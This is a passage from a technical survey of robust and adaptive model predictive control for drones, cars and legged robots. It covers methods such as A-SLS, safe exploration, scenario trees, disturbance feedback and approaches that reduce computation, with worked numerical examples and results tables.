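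Srinivasan and colleagues apply the idea to the tube itself, for nonlinear systems. Most robust adaptive controllers plan as if the current parameter set will stay the same over the whole horizon, even though they will update it at the next step. Their method, A-SLS, plans with the sets that are guaranteed to contain the parameters after each future measurement.

Suppose x⁺ = x + u + θ + w, where θ is a constant wind between −0.3 and 0.3 and w is noise with |w| ≤ 0.05. If feedback cancels each deviation in one step, an ordinary tube has a half-width of 0.35 at every step. But after the first transition, the controller can calculate θ + w₀, which gives θ to within 0.05. From the second step on, it can subtract this estimate of the wind, so the half-width is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. This bound holds for every allowed θ and w, so the planner can use it before the first measurement. With a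 state limit of 1, the nominal trajectory can then go up to 0.90 instead of 0.65.

A-SLS generalises this calculation in three steps:

1. It adds the parameter estimate θ̂ to the state, so the planned feedback can respond to changes in the estimate as well as to deviations from the path.
2. It forecasts the size of the parameter set along each candidate plan. For one parameter, the set's radius follows r⁺ = (1 − K)r + Kν, where ν is the largest error in a single measurement of the parameter and K is the weight given to that measurement.
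3. It expresses the future estimation errors in terms of the initial parameter error and the noise that caused them, then computes the tube by system level synthesis.

The third step avoids counting the same noise twice. In the example, suppose the initial state and the first input are zero, and the second input cancels only the estimated wind. The first noise value shifts the state and the estimate by the same amount, so its two effects cancel. The state after two steps is then θ + w₁, which is at most 0.35 in size. Bounding the two effects separately would give 0.45.

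For nonlinear systems, A-SLS also adds a bound on the linearisation error, which must hold for every parameter in the initial set. Srinivasan and colleagues explain how to obtain recursive feasibility by adding a robust invariant terminal set, but their basic planning problem doesn't include one.

Measurement noise also limits the forecast. The new radius is a weighted average of r and ν, so it can't fall below the error of the best single measurement. Set-membership estimation can reduce the error further when the noise is informative, but no planner can guarantee this in advance.

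### Tests of A-SLS

In simulations of a simple car, A-SLS shrank the position tube to 18 percent of its volume without adaptation when the unknown parameters acted through the same channels as the inputs, and to 53 percent when they didn't. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared A-SLS with two other adaptive methods on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The quadrotor's mass was uncertain by 1 percent, the horizon was ten steps, and the controller had 50 milliseconds per step.

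| Method | Median solve time | Typical tube size (A-SLS = 1) | Final radius of the parameter set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-SLS | 5.5 ms | 1 | 0.0013 |
| A-SLS with set-membership estimation | 5.4 ms | 0.7 | 0.0001 |
| Adaptive disturbance feedback | 188 ms | 1 | 0.00005 |
| Adaptive contraction metric | 887 ms | over 1,000 | 0.00007 |

All the methods started with a radius of 0.026 and reached the goal. Only the two versions of A-SLS ran in real time, using a solver for graphics processors. But the standard version's tube was no smaller than that of disturbance feedback, and its final parameter set was the largest. The tests don't include a version of A-SLS that learns without forecasting, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the forecast.

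A variant adds a reward for plans with less measurement noise. On a quadrotor model with three unknown wind parameters and weaker noise at higher altitudes, this reward made the drone climb before flying to its goal. The typical volume of the parameter set fell to about 2 percent of that under ordinary A-SLS, and the average distance from the goal at the end fell from 3.4 to 1.2 centimetres. This reward also needs a weight.

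The largest test used a simulated four-legged robot with 61 states, 12 inputs and unknown damping in eight joints. It had to walk past an obstacle for 500 steps of 32 milliseconds. A-SLS succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, with a median solve time of 16.1 milliseconds. The same kind of controller without adaptation remained stable in 24. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made the model errors larger than the assumed bounds, so the guarantee did not apply, but the result shows that the method tolerated some violation of its assumptions.

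The controller also flew a 35-gram Crazyflie drone 15 times. It started with an estimate of 13.5 for the ratio of acceleration to thrust, while a separate measurement had given 12.26. Because the estimate was too high, the controller commanded too little thrust and the drone sank at first. The drone regained height as the estimate converged, after about 0.55 seconds, and reached the goal in every flight. The guaranteed interval shrank much less than the error in the estimate, from 2 on either side to about 1.1. The median solve time was 8.15 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor.

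### Exploring everything within safe reach

A forecast improves the current plan, but it doesn't show that the controller will eventually explore enough. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) prove that it will when the robot's dynamics are known but the locations of obstacles are not. A Gaussian process models an unknown function q, which is negative in unsafe places. The robot may visit only places that it can reach safely and from which it can return safely to a known safe set within time T. It measures q at any of these places where the upper and lower bounds on q differ by at least ε, and it stops when none remain.

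It must stop eventually, because each of these measurements provides a minimum amount of information and the kernel limits the total. If n is the number of measurements, then

n·ε² ≤ C·β_n·γ_n.

Here γ_n is the most information that n measurements could provide, β_n sets the width of the bounds, and C depends on the noise. For common kernels β_n·γ_n grows more slowly than n, so the inequality fails beyond some n*. Exploration takes at most n*(T + T_c), where T_c is the longest time needed to move between two points of the safe set. By then, with the chosen probability, the robot has found every place it could visit and return from while keeping q at or above ε.

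The theorem requires a bound on the norm of q, a safe starting set, and reachable regions without degenerate shapes such as isolated curves. The robot must also be able to approach the edge of the region known to be safe. A pendulum that can turn in only one direction fails this condition because it can't turn back once it is close enough to detect an obstacle. Cars and drones usually satisfy it.

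In 40 simulated runs with a wheeled robot, every version of the method explored the whole region without a violation. Replanning after each measurement was faster than returning to the safe set each time. Prajapat and colleagues set β by hand, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

If the dynamics are also unknown, the robot can't be sure of reaching the place it wants to measure. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, show that the robot learns something whether or not it gets there. The plan must be safe under every model that fits the data and must reach an uncertain state under at least one of them. If the robot reaches that state, it takes an informative measurement. If it ends up far from there, the model that predicted it would arrive must have been wrong somewhere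 along the path, and the robot has recorded data where the error occurred.

To guarantee a measurement with uncertainty of at least ε_c, the planner has to aim for a state with a higher uncertainty ε_d. The gap can grow exponentially with the horizon. If there is no noise and the Lipschitz constants are 1 for the controlled system and 0.1 for its uncertainty, ε_d is 1.1ᴴ times ε_c for a horizon of H steps, which is 2.6 times for ten steps and 117 times for fifty.

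The resulting algorithm, SageDynX, compares the best reward it can guarantee with the best reward possible under any plausible model, and stops exploring when the two are close, so it doesn't explore everything. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it stops in finite time. The proof requires a norm bound, a safe starting set, and accurate knowledge of the dynamics inside that set from the start. Noise limits how close to optimal the final policy can be. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, tracking error was measured relative to a controller that knew the dynamics. SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much of this error as controllers that did not learn or that explored first and performed the task afterwards.

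### Exploring only when the budget allows

Naveed and colleagues treat exploration as a separate decision. Their method, Dual-gatekeeper, repeatedly generates pairs of plans, one informative and one that continues the task. It discards any pair in which either plan fails a safety check, and any informative plan whose predicted extra cost would exceed a fixed limit. It then chooses the remaining informative plan that is expected to shrink the parameter set most, giving more weight to earlier reductions. If no informative plan remains, it continues the task.

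They tested it on a simulated quadrotor with unknown drag, using tube MPC for safety, and on the simulated race car, using random trials to check each plan. The table gives times in seconds.

| Method | Drone, course 1 | Drone, course 2 | Drone, course 3 | Car, one lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 244.85 |
| Learning from ordinary operation | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 | 77.10 |
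| Weighted reward for information | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 | 77.90 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 76.40 |

Dual-gatekeeper was fastest every time, but learning from normal operation alone accounted for at least 90 percent of the time saved. Normal driving and flying were informative enough in these tasks. Active exploration should matter more in tasks like the opening example, where normal operation reveals little.

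The drone's safety guarantee covers every parameter in the set and every allowed disturbance. The car's guarantee is probabilistic and applies to one planning step at a time, not to a whole lap. In a separate low-friction test, plans approved with failure tolerances of 5 and 10 percent exceeded the tyre-force limit when the car carried them out, while a plan approved at 1 percent stayed within it.

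### A poor first model and a wrong one

All these methods explore only where the current model can certify safety, so a poor first model can block exploration permanently. Suppose a drone must fly through a doorway with 10 centimetres to spare on each side, but its tube extends 15 centimetres to each side. If the uncertainty comes from an unknown thrust coefficient, the drone can measure that in the open and then fly through. If it comes from airflow in the doorway that measurements elsewhere cannot reveal, the drone can never collect the data it needs. Koller and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their pendulum experiment, where a controller with a one-step horizon soon stopped learning much. The guarantees of Prajapat and colleagues also exclude safe policies that the robot could discover only by trying unsafe ones. An engineer would have to supply the missing data another way, such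 as from a flight by a human pilot.

A forecast of learning also relies on the model having the right form. In the wind example, suppose the model treats the wind as constant, but the wind is actually 0.1 at the first step and 0.3 at the second. The deviation at the second step can reach 0.30, three times the forecast half-width of 0.10. The ordinary tube, with a half-width of 0.35, would contain it. In Dual-gatekeeper, a wrong forecast of how much the set will shrink can only lead to a poor choice among plans that have already passed the safety check. A-SLS uses the forecast to set the safety margin, so a wrong forecast can make the margin too small.

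A-SLS may also make it harder to notice that its model is wrong. When disturbances exceed the assumed bounds, set-membership estimation can break down and return an empty set, which is a useful warning. The A-SLS update keeps working, which Srinivasan and colleagues count as an advantage, but its set never becomes empty, so the engineer would need a separate check on the prediction errors.

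## Why robust MPC has been expensive for large and nonlinear systems

Several controllers in the preceding sections took longer than one time step to compute an input. The pendulum controller of Prajapat and colleagues, for example, needed 105 milliseconds, while its time step was 15 milliseconds.

Robust MPC needs computation at three times. Before the controller runs, the engineer computes feedback gains, invariant sets and constraint margins, which can take hours without delaying the controller. At each control step, the controller solves a planning problem, and a drone that acts twenty times a second has 50 milliseconds to do this. The solver evaluates the model many times during each step, so a slow learned model can use up the 50 milliseconds by itself.

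| Computation | When it runs | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program for one nominal plan | every control step | in proportion to the horizon, and with the cube of the number of states and inputs |
| Planning for every extreme disturbance sequence | every control step | exponentially with the horizon times the number of disturbance dimensions |
| Disturbance feedback | every control step | the number of gains grows with the square of the horizon |
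| Reachability analysis on a grid | usually before the controller runs | exponentially with the number of states |
| Gaussian process variance | every model evaluation | with the square of the number of measurements |

Most of the counts below are for a drone with 12 states, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. It has four motors and plans 20 steps ahead, so an ordinary plan has 80 inputs.

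### Why a fixed tube adds little to ordinary MPC

If the model is linear and known, and the engineer fixes the feedback gain in advance, robust MPC takes about as much online computation as ordinary MPC. Tightening the constraints moves each face of the constraint set inward without adding any faces, so the controller still chooses 80 inputs subject to the same number of inequalities. It can also use the same solvers, which work through the horizon one step at a time, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles the computation. Leeman and colleagues note that most robust MPC designs fix the gain offline for efficiency.

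The offline work is small too. If every state and input of the drone has an upper and a lower limit, there are 32 limits. The margin for each limit at step i is the margin at step i − 1 plus the largest effect of one more disturbance. Over 20 steps, this takes 640 small calculations. Each is a linear program if the disturbance set is a polytope, or a sum of absolute values if it is a box.

All this depends on the nominal plan cancelling out of the equation for the deviation. Bujarbaruah shows that it no longer cancels when A or B is uncertain, even though the system is still linear. Suppose the coefficient in the system x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w could be wrong by δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.05. With K = −0.6, the deviation follows

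e⁺ = (0.5 + δ)e + δx̄ + w.

A nominal state of 0.8 can add 0.04 to the deviation in one step, while a nominal state of zero adds nothing. The engineer can assume the worst-case model error everywhere, which reduces online computation but makes the controller more cautious. Otherwise the planner has to compute the tube together with the plan.

### Planning for every extreme disturbance sequence

Min-max planning does not use a fixed gain to simplify the problem, and it must satisfy the constraints for infinitely many disturbance sequences. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004) explain in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program* that if the model is linear, the disturbance set is a polytope and the cost function is convex, the planner only has to consider the finitely many sequences in which every disturbance is at a vertex of the set.

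This is because a linear system preserves weighted averages. Suppose the planner has found a safe input for w = 0.1 and another for w = −0.1. A disturbance of 0.05 is three quarters of the first disturbance plus one quarter of the second. Mixing the two inputs in the same proportions gives the same mixture of the two resulting states, which is safe because the constraint set is convex.

For a nonlinear system, checking only the extreme disturbances can miss the worst case. If x⁺ = u − w² and |w| ≤ 1, both extremes give x⁺ = u − 1, but w = 0 gives x⁺ = u. A planner that checked only the extremes would underestimate the highest possible state by 1.

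Even where the shortcut is valid, the number of sequences soon becomes too large. A box in two dimensions has four vertices, so ten steps give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. In six dimensions the box has 64 vertices, and ten steps give 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

*Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems* (Scokaert and Mayne, 1998) brought feedback into this kind of planning. The method assigns an input sequence to each extreme disturbance sequence, subject to what Kerrigan and Maciejowski call a causality constraint. If two disturbance sequences have been identical so far, their next input must be the same, because the controller has no information yet to distinguish them. Sharing reduces the number of separate inputs, but with four vertices and ten steps, the plan still contains 1 + 4 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 inputs for each motor, compared with 10 in an ordinary plan.

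The min-max MPC problem is convex, but *Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control using Chordality* (2018) stresses that this doesn't make it tractable in general. Restricting the uncertainty to finitely many values helps, but the number of equations then grows exponentially with the length of the horizon.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski choose a cost function that turns the whole problem into one linear program, whose solution is a piecewise affine function of the current state. The engineer can compute this function offline, so the controller only has to find which piece applies. However, the linear program still contains all the extreme disturbance sequences. Each piece also corresponds to a different combination of active constraints, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

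### Scenario trees

*Multi-stage MPC* applies the same idea to nonlinear systems. It represents the uncertainty by a few chosen values, such as low, middle and high for each unknown parameter, and the plan branches at every step into one path per combination. The resulting *scenario tree* lets later inputs depend on what the controller will have measured by then. In *Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of a Batch Bioreactor*, Lucia and Engell name the tree's exponential growth with the horizon and the number of uncertainties as the approach's main challenge. With three values for one parameter, a tree of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion paths. With a second three-valued parameter, each step has nine branches, and the tree reaches the same number of paths in ten steps.

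Engineers therefore usually stop the branching early, at the *robust horizon*. *Stability Properties of the Adaptive Horizon Multi-Stage MPC* (2023) gives an example with three branches per step and a robust horizon of two. The tree then has nine scenarios, each of which keeps its last parameter value until the end. A 20-step plan needs 166 inputs per motor, instead of 1.7 billion for the full tree.

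Whether the short tree is adequate depends on how the uncertainty changes over time. A drone's unknown payload stays the same throughout the flight, so the tree needs to branch only once to represent it. Gusts can change at every step, so a tree that stops branching after two steps omits almost all possible gust sequences. In both cases, the tree covers only the payload or gust values chosen for its branches, and a nonlinear system may behave worse at a value between them.

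A tube can cover some of the uncertainty that the tree leaves out, but the combination isn't always faster to compute. *Tube-enhanced Multi-stage MPC for Flexible Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2020) tested a controller that combines the two at different robust horizons. It took less time than the full tree at robust horizons of zero and one, but more at horizons from two to four because the tube added so many constraints. Shortening the robust horizon below four also shrank the set of states from which the controller could find a plan.

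Dynamic programming on a grid of states avoids the scenario tree, and its work grows only linearly with the horizon. Villanueva, Quirynen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust MPC via Min-Max Differential Inequalities*, point out that scenario trees may therefore be even worse than dynamic programming, although the work of dynamic programming grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 grid points per axis, two states and ten steps take 100,000 point updates, compared with about a million extreme disturbance sequences. With six states and six disturbance dimensions, there are 10¹³ updates and 10¹⁸ sequences. The grid requires fewer computations in both cases, but 10¹³ updates, each a small min-max problem, are far too many for a controller to do in flight.

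### Optimising the feedback

Disturbance feedback replaces exponential growth with quadratic growth. Because the policy is linear, each future state is a nominal value plus a weighted sum of the past disturbances. If the disturbance set is a box, the worst case is a sum of absolute weights, and the planner never has to list the vertices. Bujarbaruah works through the system x⁺ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 1, which has to end within 1 of zero after three steps. The eight extreme disturbance sequences reduce to a single bound on the final deviation,

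|1 + Φ₁,₀ + Φ₂,₀| + |1 + Φ₂,₁| + 1,

where Φ_k,j is the response of input k to disturbance j. For other polytopes, the duality of linear programs does the same job with a limited number of extra variables.

For the drone, a box of 12-dimensional disturbances has 4,096 vertices, so there are 2²⁴⁰ possible sequences of vertices over 20 steps. Disturbance feedback has a 4 × 12 gain matrix for each pair of a disturbance and a later input. Over 20 steps there are 20 × 19/2 = 190 such pairs, so the planner computes 9,120 gain entries in addition to the 80 nominal inputs. Over 40 steps, it computes 37,440 entries and 160 inputs.

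Besides the gains, the usual formulation adds a variable for each absolute value, because a quadratic program can't contain absolute values directly. For the drone, this adds 9,120 variables for the input responses and 27,360 for the state responses.

A solver that ignores the problem's structure does work proportional to the cube of the number of variables. Going from 80 variables to 9,200 multiplies that work by about 1.5 million. Since the number of gains grows with the square of the horizon, doubling the horizon multiplies the work by about 64.

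Most of this work is unnecessary because each disturbance has its own chain of responses through time, and the chains affect each other only through the shared limits on states and inputs. Goulart and co-authors developed the convex formulation in 2006, and in 2008 they built a solver that exploits its structure. According to Leeman and colleagues, the solver needs work of order N³ per iteration, so doubling the horizon N multiplies the work by eight. This was a large improvement, but in ordinary MPC, doubling the horizon only doubles the work.

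Larger policies can also need more data. *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022) plans with sampled disturbance sequences instead of a known bound. Its theorem requires a number of samples proportional to d + ln(1/β), where d is the number of decision variables and β is the accepted chance that the samples are misleading. With β = 0.01, adding disturbance feedback to the drone's plan multiplies the required number by 109. In the paper's simulation, far fewer samples were enough for good performance. The paper also suggests letting each input respond only to the latest disturbance, which would leave the drone with 912 gain entries, but the planner could no longer postpone a correction until the motors have thrust to spare.

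### Describing sets in many dimensions

A box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ vertices. The drone's box has 24 faces and 4,096 vertices, and the box for a walking robot with 61 states has 122 faces and about 2 × 10¹⁸ vertices. A computation that is easy with a list of faces may therefore be impossible with a list of vertices, and converting one list into the other can take exponential time.

Tightening a constraint involves only the constraint's own faces, but adding sets is harder. In the plane, the Minkowski sum of two polygons has at most as many edges as the two polygons combined. In three or more dimensions, edges of one set combine with edges of the other to form new faces, so the number of faces can multiply. For a box-shaped disturbance set, the exact cross-section of a tube after 20 steps has up to 80 faces for a system with two states, 3,540 with three and 381 million with six.

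Tube MPC with growing margins doesn't need an explicit description of this set, because it uses the tube's width only in the directions of the limits. Other designs do need the set. For example, a planner that can choose the nominal starting point must check that the measured state lies inside a cross-section around that point. In such designs, engineers replace the exact set with a simpler and larger one.

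Terminal sets cause the same difficulty. The standard method starts with all states that respect the limits, removes those from which a disturbance could push the system out of the set at the next step, and repeats this until the set stops changing. With a fixed gain, each pass adds up to 32 inequalities for the drone. If deviations shrink by 1 percent per step, they take about 300 steps to fall to a twentieth of their size. A similar number of passes would produce up to 9,600 inequalities. Many would be redundant, but testing each one requires solving a linear program.

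Leaving the terminal controller free gives a larger set but takes much more computation. Each pass must then find the states from which *some* input is safe, which means eliminating the inputs from the inequalities. Eliminating one input by the textbook method can turn 100 inequalities into 2,500, and the drone has four inputs to eliminate in every pass.

An ellipsoid centred on the target takes only 78 numbers to describe for a system with 12 states, and Bujarbaruah notes that the size of the design problem grows only polynomially with the number of states. However, ellipsoids fit badly into constraint sets with corners, and Bujarbaruah says the resulting controllers are often conservative.

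A grid can represent a set of any shape, including the safe sets of nonlinear systems, which is why Fisac and colleagues used one. With 100 points per axis, a grid has 10,000 points for two states and 10¹² for six, which would take 8 terabytes to store at one number per point. For the 12-state drone, it would have 10²⁴ points. Using 20 points per axis reduces the six-state grid to 64 million points, but neighbouring points are about 10 centimetres apart in height if the drone flies between the ground and two metres. The quadrotor that crossed a table with 2 centimetres to spare would need a much finer grid.

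### What nonlinear dynamics add

For a nonlinear system, even ordinary MPC must solve several optimization problems per control step. The usual method, *sequential quadratic programming*, approximates the dynamics with a linear model around the current plan, solves the resulting quadratic program, adjusts the plan and repeats. If the drone needs ten rounds, each must finish within 5 milliseconds. Fang and Chou (2026) say in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* that for legged robots with more than 60 states, nonlinear MPC is often too slow for real time even without a robust guarantee.

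Robust MPC requires more computation in every solver round because each change to the plan also changes the tube and the constraint margins. An ellipsoidal tube adds 78 numbers to the 12 nominal states, for a total of 90 per time step. If the solver treats all 90 as ordinary states, each round takes about 400 times as much computation, because the work grows with the cube of the number of states.

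The linear approximation also has an error of its own, which a strict guarantee must include. Villanueva and colleagues describe earlier methods that treat it as an additional disturbance. Within a distance r of the planned angle, the error in a linear approximation of sin θ is at most r²/2. A wider tube therefore has a larger error, which widens the tube further. Suppose feedback multiplies deviations by 0.8 per step and new disturbances add at most b. The tube's half-width then follows

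r⁺ = 0.8r + r²/2 + b.

With b = 0.015, the half-width settles at 0.1. With b = 0.025, it grows without limit, although it would settle at 0.125 if there were no approximation error. A modest increase in the disturbance can therefore leave the planner without a usable tube.

Fang and Chou's solver plans in milliseconds for robots with up to 75 states, but their formal bound does not include this error. They say an existing method could include it, though it would make the controller more conservative.

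The feedback is also hard to design. According to Fang and Chou, enforcing constraints directly on the closed loop is typically a nonconvex problem, so many methods fix the feedback before planning. The engineer then has to find feedback that works along every path the planner might choose, and an invariant set or contraction metric that proves that it does. Fang and Chou put the limit of nonlinear reachability analysis at about ten states.

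One common way to find a contraction metric is *sum-of-squares programming*, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For a polynomial of degree six, this requires finding a suitable matrix with 20 rows for three variables, 455 rows for 12 and 5,456 rows for 30. An engineer can instead check the contraction condition at sampled states, which takes less computation, but this doesn't prove that the condition holds between those states without a bound on how fast it can change.

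Villanueva and colleagues avoid some of this computation. They derive a condition under which some feedback keeps the state inside a given tube, so the planner can optimise the tube without choosing a formula for the feedback. The computation grows linearly with the horizon. However, the method requires dynamics that are linear in the input, and with ellipsoidal tubes the planner must satisfy matrix inequalities along the whole horizon. They tested the method on a mass attached to a spring and a damper.

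### What learning adds

A learned model makes every round of the solver slower. Computing the variances of a Gaussian process (GP) with 1,500 measurements takes 270 million multiplications per round, or 2.7 billion over ten rounds. A controller that plans twenty times a second then has to perform 54 billion multiplications per second for the variances alone. The solver also has to compute how the variances change with the plan. If it estimates this by perturbing each of the drone's 12 states and four inputs in turn, it evaluates the GP 17 times at every step of the plan instead of once.

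The computation needed to evaluate a neural network depends on the size of the network, not on the amount of data. With 16 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and six outputs, one prediction takes 19,200 multiplications, compared with 13.5 million for the GP's variances. But an error bound based on the nearest measurement still requires a search through the data at each predicted state.

When a controller learns from new data, its model changes, and so do the best feedback gain, tube and terminal set, which an engineer would otherwise compute once. Recomputing them can take minutes, as with the safe sets of Fisac and colleagues. The controller can keep using the old sets while they remain valid, but it then benefits only partly from the new data.

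In set-membership estimation, the description of the parameter set can grow quickly. If the noise lies in a box, each transition of a 12-state system adds 24 inequalities, or 28,800 per minute at twenty steps a second, before redundant ones are removed. If every entry of A and B is unknown, there are 192 parameters. Fitting a box around the set then takes 384 linear programs, which is feasible, but the box has 2¹⁹² corners, too many for any planner to check.

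Dey and Bhasin's adaptive tube controller recomputes its tube and terminal set during operation and chooses a separate input for every corner of every cross-section. This is manageable in their two-state example, but the 12-state drone would need more than 300,000 inputs with a box-shaped cross-section.

Dey and Bhasin suggest capping the number of corners of the parameter set, and they also limit the number of corners of the tube's cross-section. Once the parameter set reaches its cap, the controller stops updating it. This limits the computing time, but the controller no longer becomes less cautious as more data arrive. They also mention simpler enclosing sets, which would let the controller keep learning but with some loss of accuracy.

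If an updated estimate makes the planning problem infeasible, the controller can return to the old estimate, but it must then solve a second problem within the same time step. Dey and Bhasin propose computing the input from the previous plan and the newly measured state instead. Without this option, the processor must be fast enough to solve both problems in one time step.

### A pendulum with a high-dimensional model

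Koopman models extend the state to make the dynamics easier to predict, but sets and metrics take more computation as the extended state's dimension grows. De Jong and Lazar (2026), in *Tube MPC for Bilinear Koopman Models using Robust Control Contraction Metrics*, encountered this problem with a simulated pendulum that has only two ordinary states. They learned a bilinear Koopman model from 50,000 samples and planned 30 steps ahead with a tube in the extended state.

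In de Jong and Lazar's first design, each plan had to end in an invariant terminal set. The sets they computed for several target positions had more than 400 constraints because of the dimension of the extended state. These constraints slowed the controller so much that simulating it was impractical. They therefore let the plan end anywhere within the tightened limits. This made simulation practical, but the system isn't guaranteed to be able to stay in that larger set, so their proof of recursive feasibility doesn't cover the controller they tested.

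The extended state also rules out sum-of-squares programming, so they trained neural networks to represent the metric and the feedback. The theory requires the contraction condition to hold everywhere, which means that every eigenvalue of a certain matrix must be positive at every point. At the points they sampled, only about 90 percent of the eigenvalues were positive, so the condition failed at about one point in ten or more.

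Even without the terminal sets, the controller was too slow for a real pendulum. It computed two rounds each of the plan and the shortest path between the planned and measured states, which the feedback law needs. These computations averaged 0.102 seconds on a laptop processor, about three times the sampling time of 0.033 seconds. De Jong and Lazar attribute most of the total, 0.079 seconds, to the path and the feedback.

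Higuchi and Sato avoid the high-dimensional metric by returning to the ordinary state after each predicted step, so the size of their metric does not depend on how many functions the Koopman model uses. The tradeoff, as de Jong and Lazar point out, is that Higuchi and Sato's planning problem is nonlinear and includes the distance under the metric as a constraint. De Jong and Lazar instead solve a sequence of convex problems.

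## Methods that cut the computing time

In the operation counts for the 12-state drone, an ellipsoidal tube multiplied the work of each solver round by about 400. Engineers can avoid much of this work by designing the tube before the flight, or by using a solver that exploits how little the tube and the feedback change from one round to the next.

### Designing the tube before the flight

With a linear model and a fixed gain, robust MPC takes about as long to compute as ordinary MPC. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that comes close to this speed for nonlinear systems. As with a contraction metric, the engineer designs a distance and a feedback law offline. The engineer chooses them so that feedback multiplies every deviation by at most ρ per step. During operation,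 the only addition to the planning problem is the tube's size s, which follows the recursion s⁺ = ρs + w̃ described earlier for robust adaptive MPC.

If the solver treats s as a thirteenth state of the drone, each round takes about 27 percent longer, because the time grows with the cube of the number of states and 13³/12³ is about 1.27. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues report a moderate increase in computing time over ordinary MPC.

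The drawback is a wider tube, because ρ has to hold at every allowed state, including states the plan never visits. Suppose feedback halves deviations at each step along the plan but shrinks them by only a tenth at the worst allowed state. If disturbances add 0.02 per step, the tube must grow to 0.2, although the real deviations never exceed 0.04. Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, add that the offline design also limits how large a system the method can handle.

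### Replacing the planner with a fitted function

The controller doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem if it has a function that maps each state to the planner's first input. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) solve a robust MPC problem offline at many states and train a neural network to reproduce the inputs. For the 12-state drone, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units needs 18,432 multiplications to compute each control input. A modern processor does this in microseconds, and the time is the same at every step.

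The control inputs that the network computes are slightly wrong, so the robust MPC it imitates is designed to treat this error as another disturbance. In the system x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, an input error of up to 0.02 raises the bound on the total disturbance to 0.12. With the best gain, the limit on the nominal state falls from 0.9 to 0.88.

The engineer then has to check that the error stays below 0.02. Hertneck and colleagues simulate the network-controlled system from random starting states and count the trajectories on which the error stays within the bound at every step. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which Higuchi and Sato later applied to Koopman models. If all of 26,500 test trajectories pass, then with 99 percent confidence at least 99 percent of new trajectories would pass too. An exact calculation for the case without failures gives the same guarantee with only 459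 trajectories. Both guarantees cover new starting states drawn from the same distribution, so a rare starting state may still fail.

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) used this approach on a real robot arm in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*. Their robust MPC follows a moving target and avoids obstacles in a single optimisation, and a neural network replaces it during operation.

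In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) replace the network and the statistical test with kernel interpolation. Their algorithm adds samples until a bound on the interpolation error is small enough everywhere in the chosen region. The bound depends on the norm of the planner's input function, which they extrapolate from samples. This is easier than estimating the norm of a real disturbance, because the engineer can compute the planner's input at any state without noise. The extrapolated norm is still an assumption, and it fails if the planner's input jumps between neighbouring states, for example where the best path switches from one side of an obstacle to the other.

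All three methods are poorly suited to learning during operation and work best when learning ends before the controller goes into service. A new disturbance set changes the planner's inputs everywhere, so the engineer has to generate new samples, fit the function again and repeat the check.

### Updating the tube between solver rounds

*Zero-order* methods keep the planner but simplify each round. They compute the tube along the latest plan, hold the resulting margins fixed while the solver improves the plan, and then recompute the tube. Zanelli, Frey and colleagues (2021) developed such a method for ellipsoidal tubes in *Zero-order robust nonlinear model predictive control with ellipsoidal uncertainty sets*. The 78 numbers that describe the drone's ellipsoid are no longer decision variables, so each quadratic program is as small as in ordinary MPC. The only extra work is propagating one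 ellipsoid along the horizon.

If the rounds converge, the margins match the final plan, so the plan satisfies the tightened constraints. It may not be the best such plan, because the solver does not account for how a different path could narrow the tube. Suppose a drone has a speed limit of 1, tightened by a margin of 0.4 − 0.2z when it climbs by z into calmer air. The planner maximises speed minus a climbing penalty of 0.1z². The best plan climbs by 1 and flies at 0.8, for a score of 0.7. A zero-order method treats the margin as fixed, so in its optimisation climbing only lowers the score. It stays at z = 0 and flies at 0.6, for a score of 0.6.

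A correction to the gradient can supply the missing information. Leeman and colleagues note that Messerer and Diehl added such a correction to a related method in 2021 so that the method would converge to a point that meets the conditions for a local optimum.

Lahr, Zanelli and colleagues (2023) extended the zero-order approach to learned models in *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-Based Model Predictive Control*, so that the computation per round grows with the cube of the number of states instead of the sixth power. They also evaluated the Gaussian process on a graphics processor.

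The solver still has to evaluate the learned model, which is awkward in practice because fast solvers such as acados run compiled code, while engineers usually train these models in Python. Lahr, Näf and colleagues (2024) connected the two with *L4acados*. In each round, Python code computes the model's predictions and derivatives for all steps of the horizon in parallel, and acados uses them to build its quadratic program. The researchers used L4acados for Gaussian process MPC on miniature race cars and on a full-size automated car making a lane change. It makes learned models faster to use, but a safety guarantee still depends on the error bound and on how the controller predicts several steps ahead.

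### One backward pass for each disturbance

Zero-order methods save time partly by leaving the feedback out of the optimisation. Optimising disturbance feedback gives a narrower tube, but for the drone it adds 9,120 gain entries to the 80 nominal inputs. A solver that treated the responses to disturbances as extra states would have 2,892 states at each of the 20 steps.

In 2024, Leeman and colleagues introduced *fast SLS*, a solver that never handles all of these variables at once. It alternates between two problems:

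1. With the margins fixed, it computes the nominal plan by solving an ordinary quadratic program.
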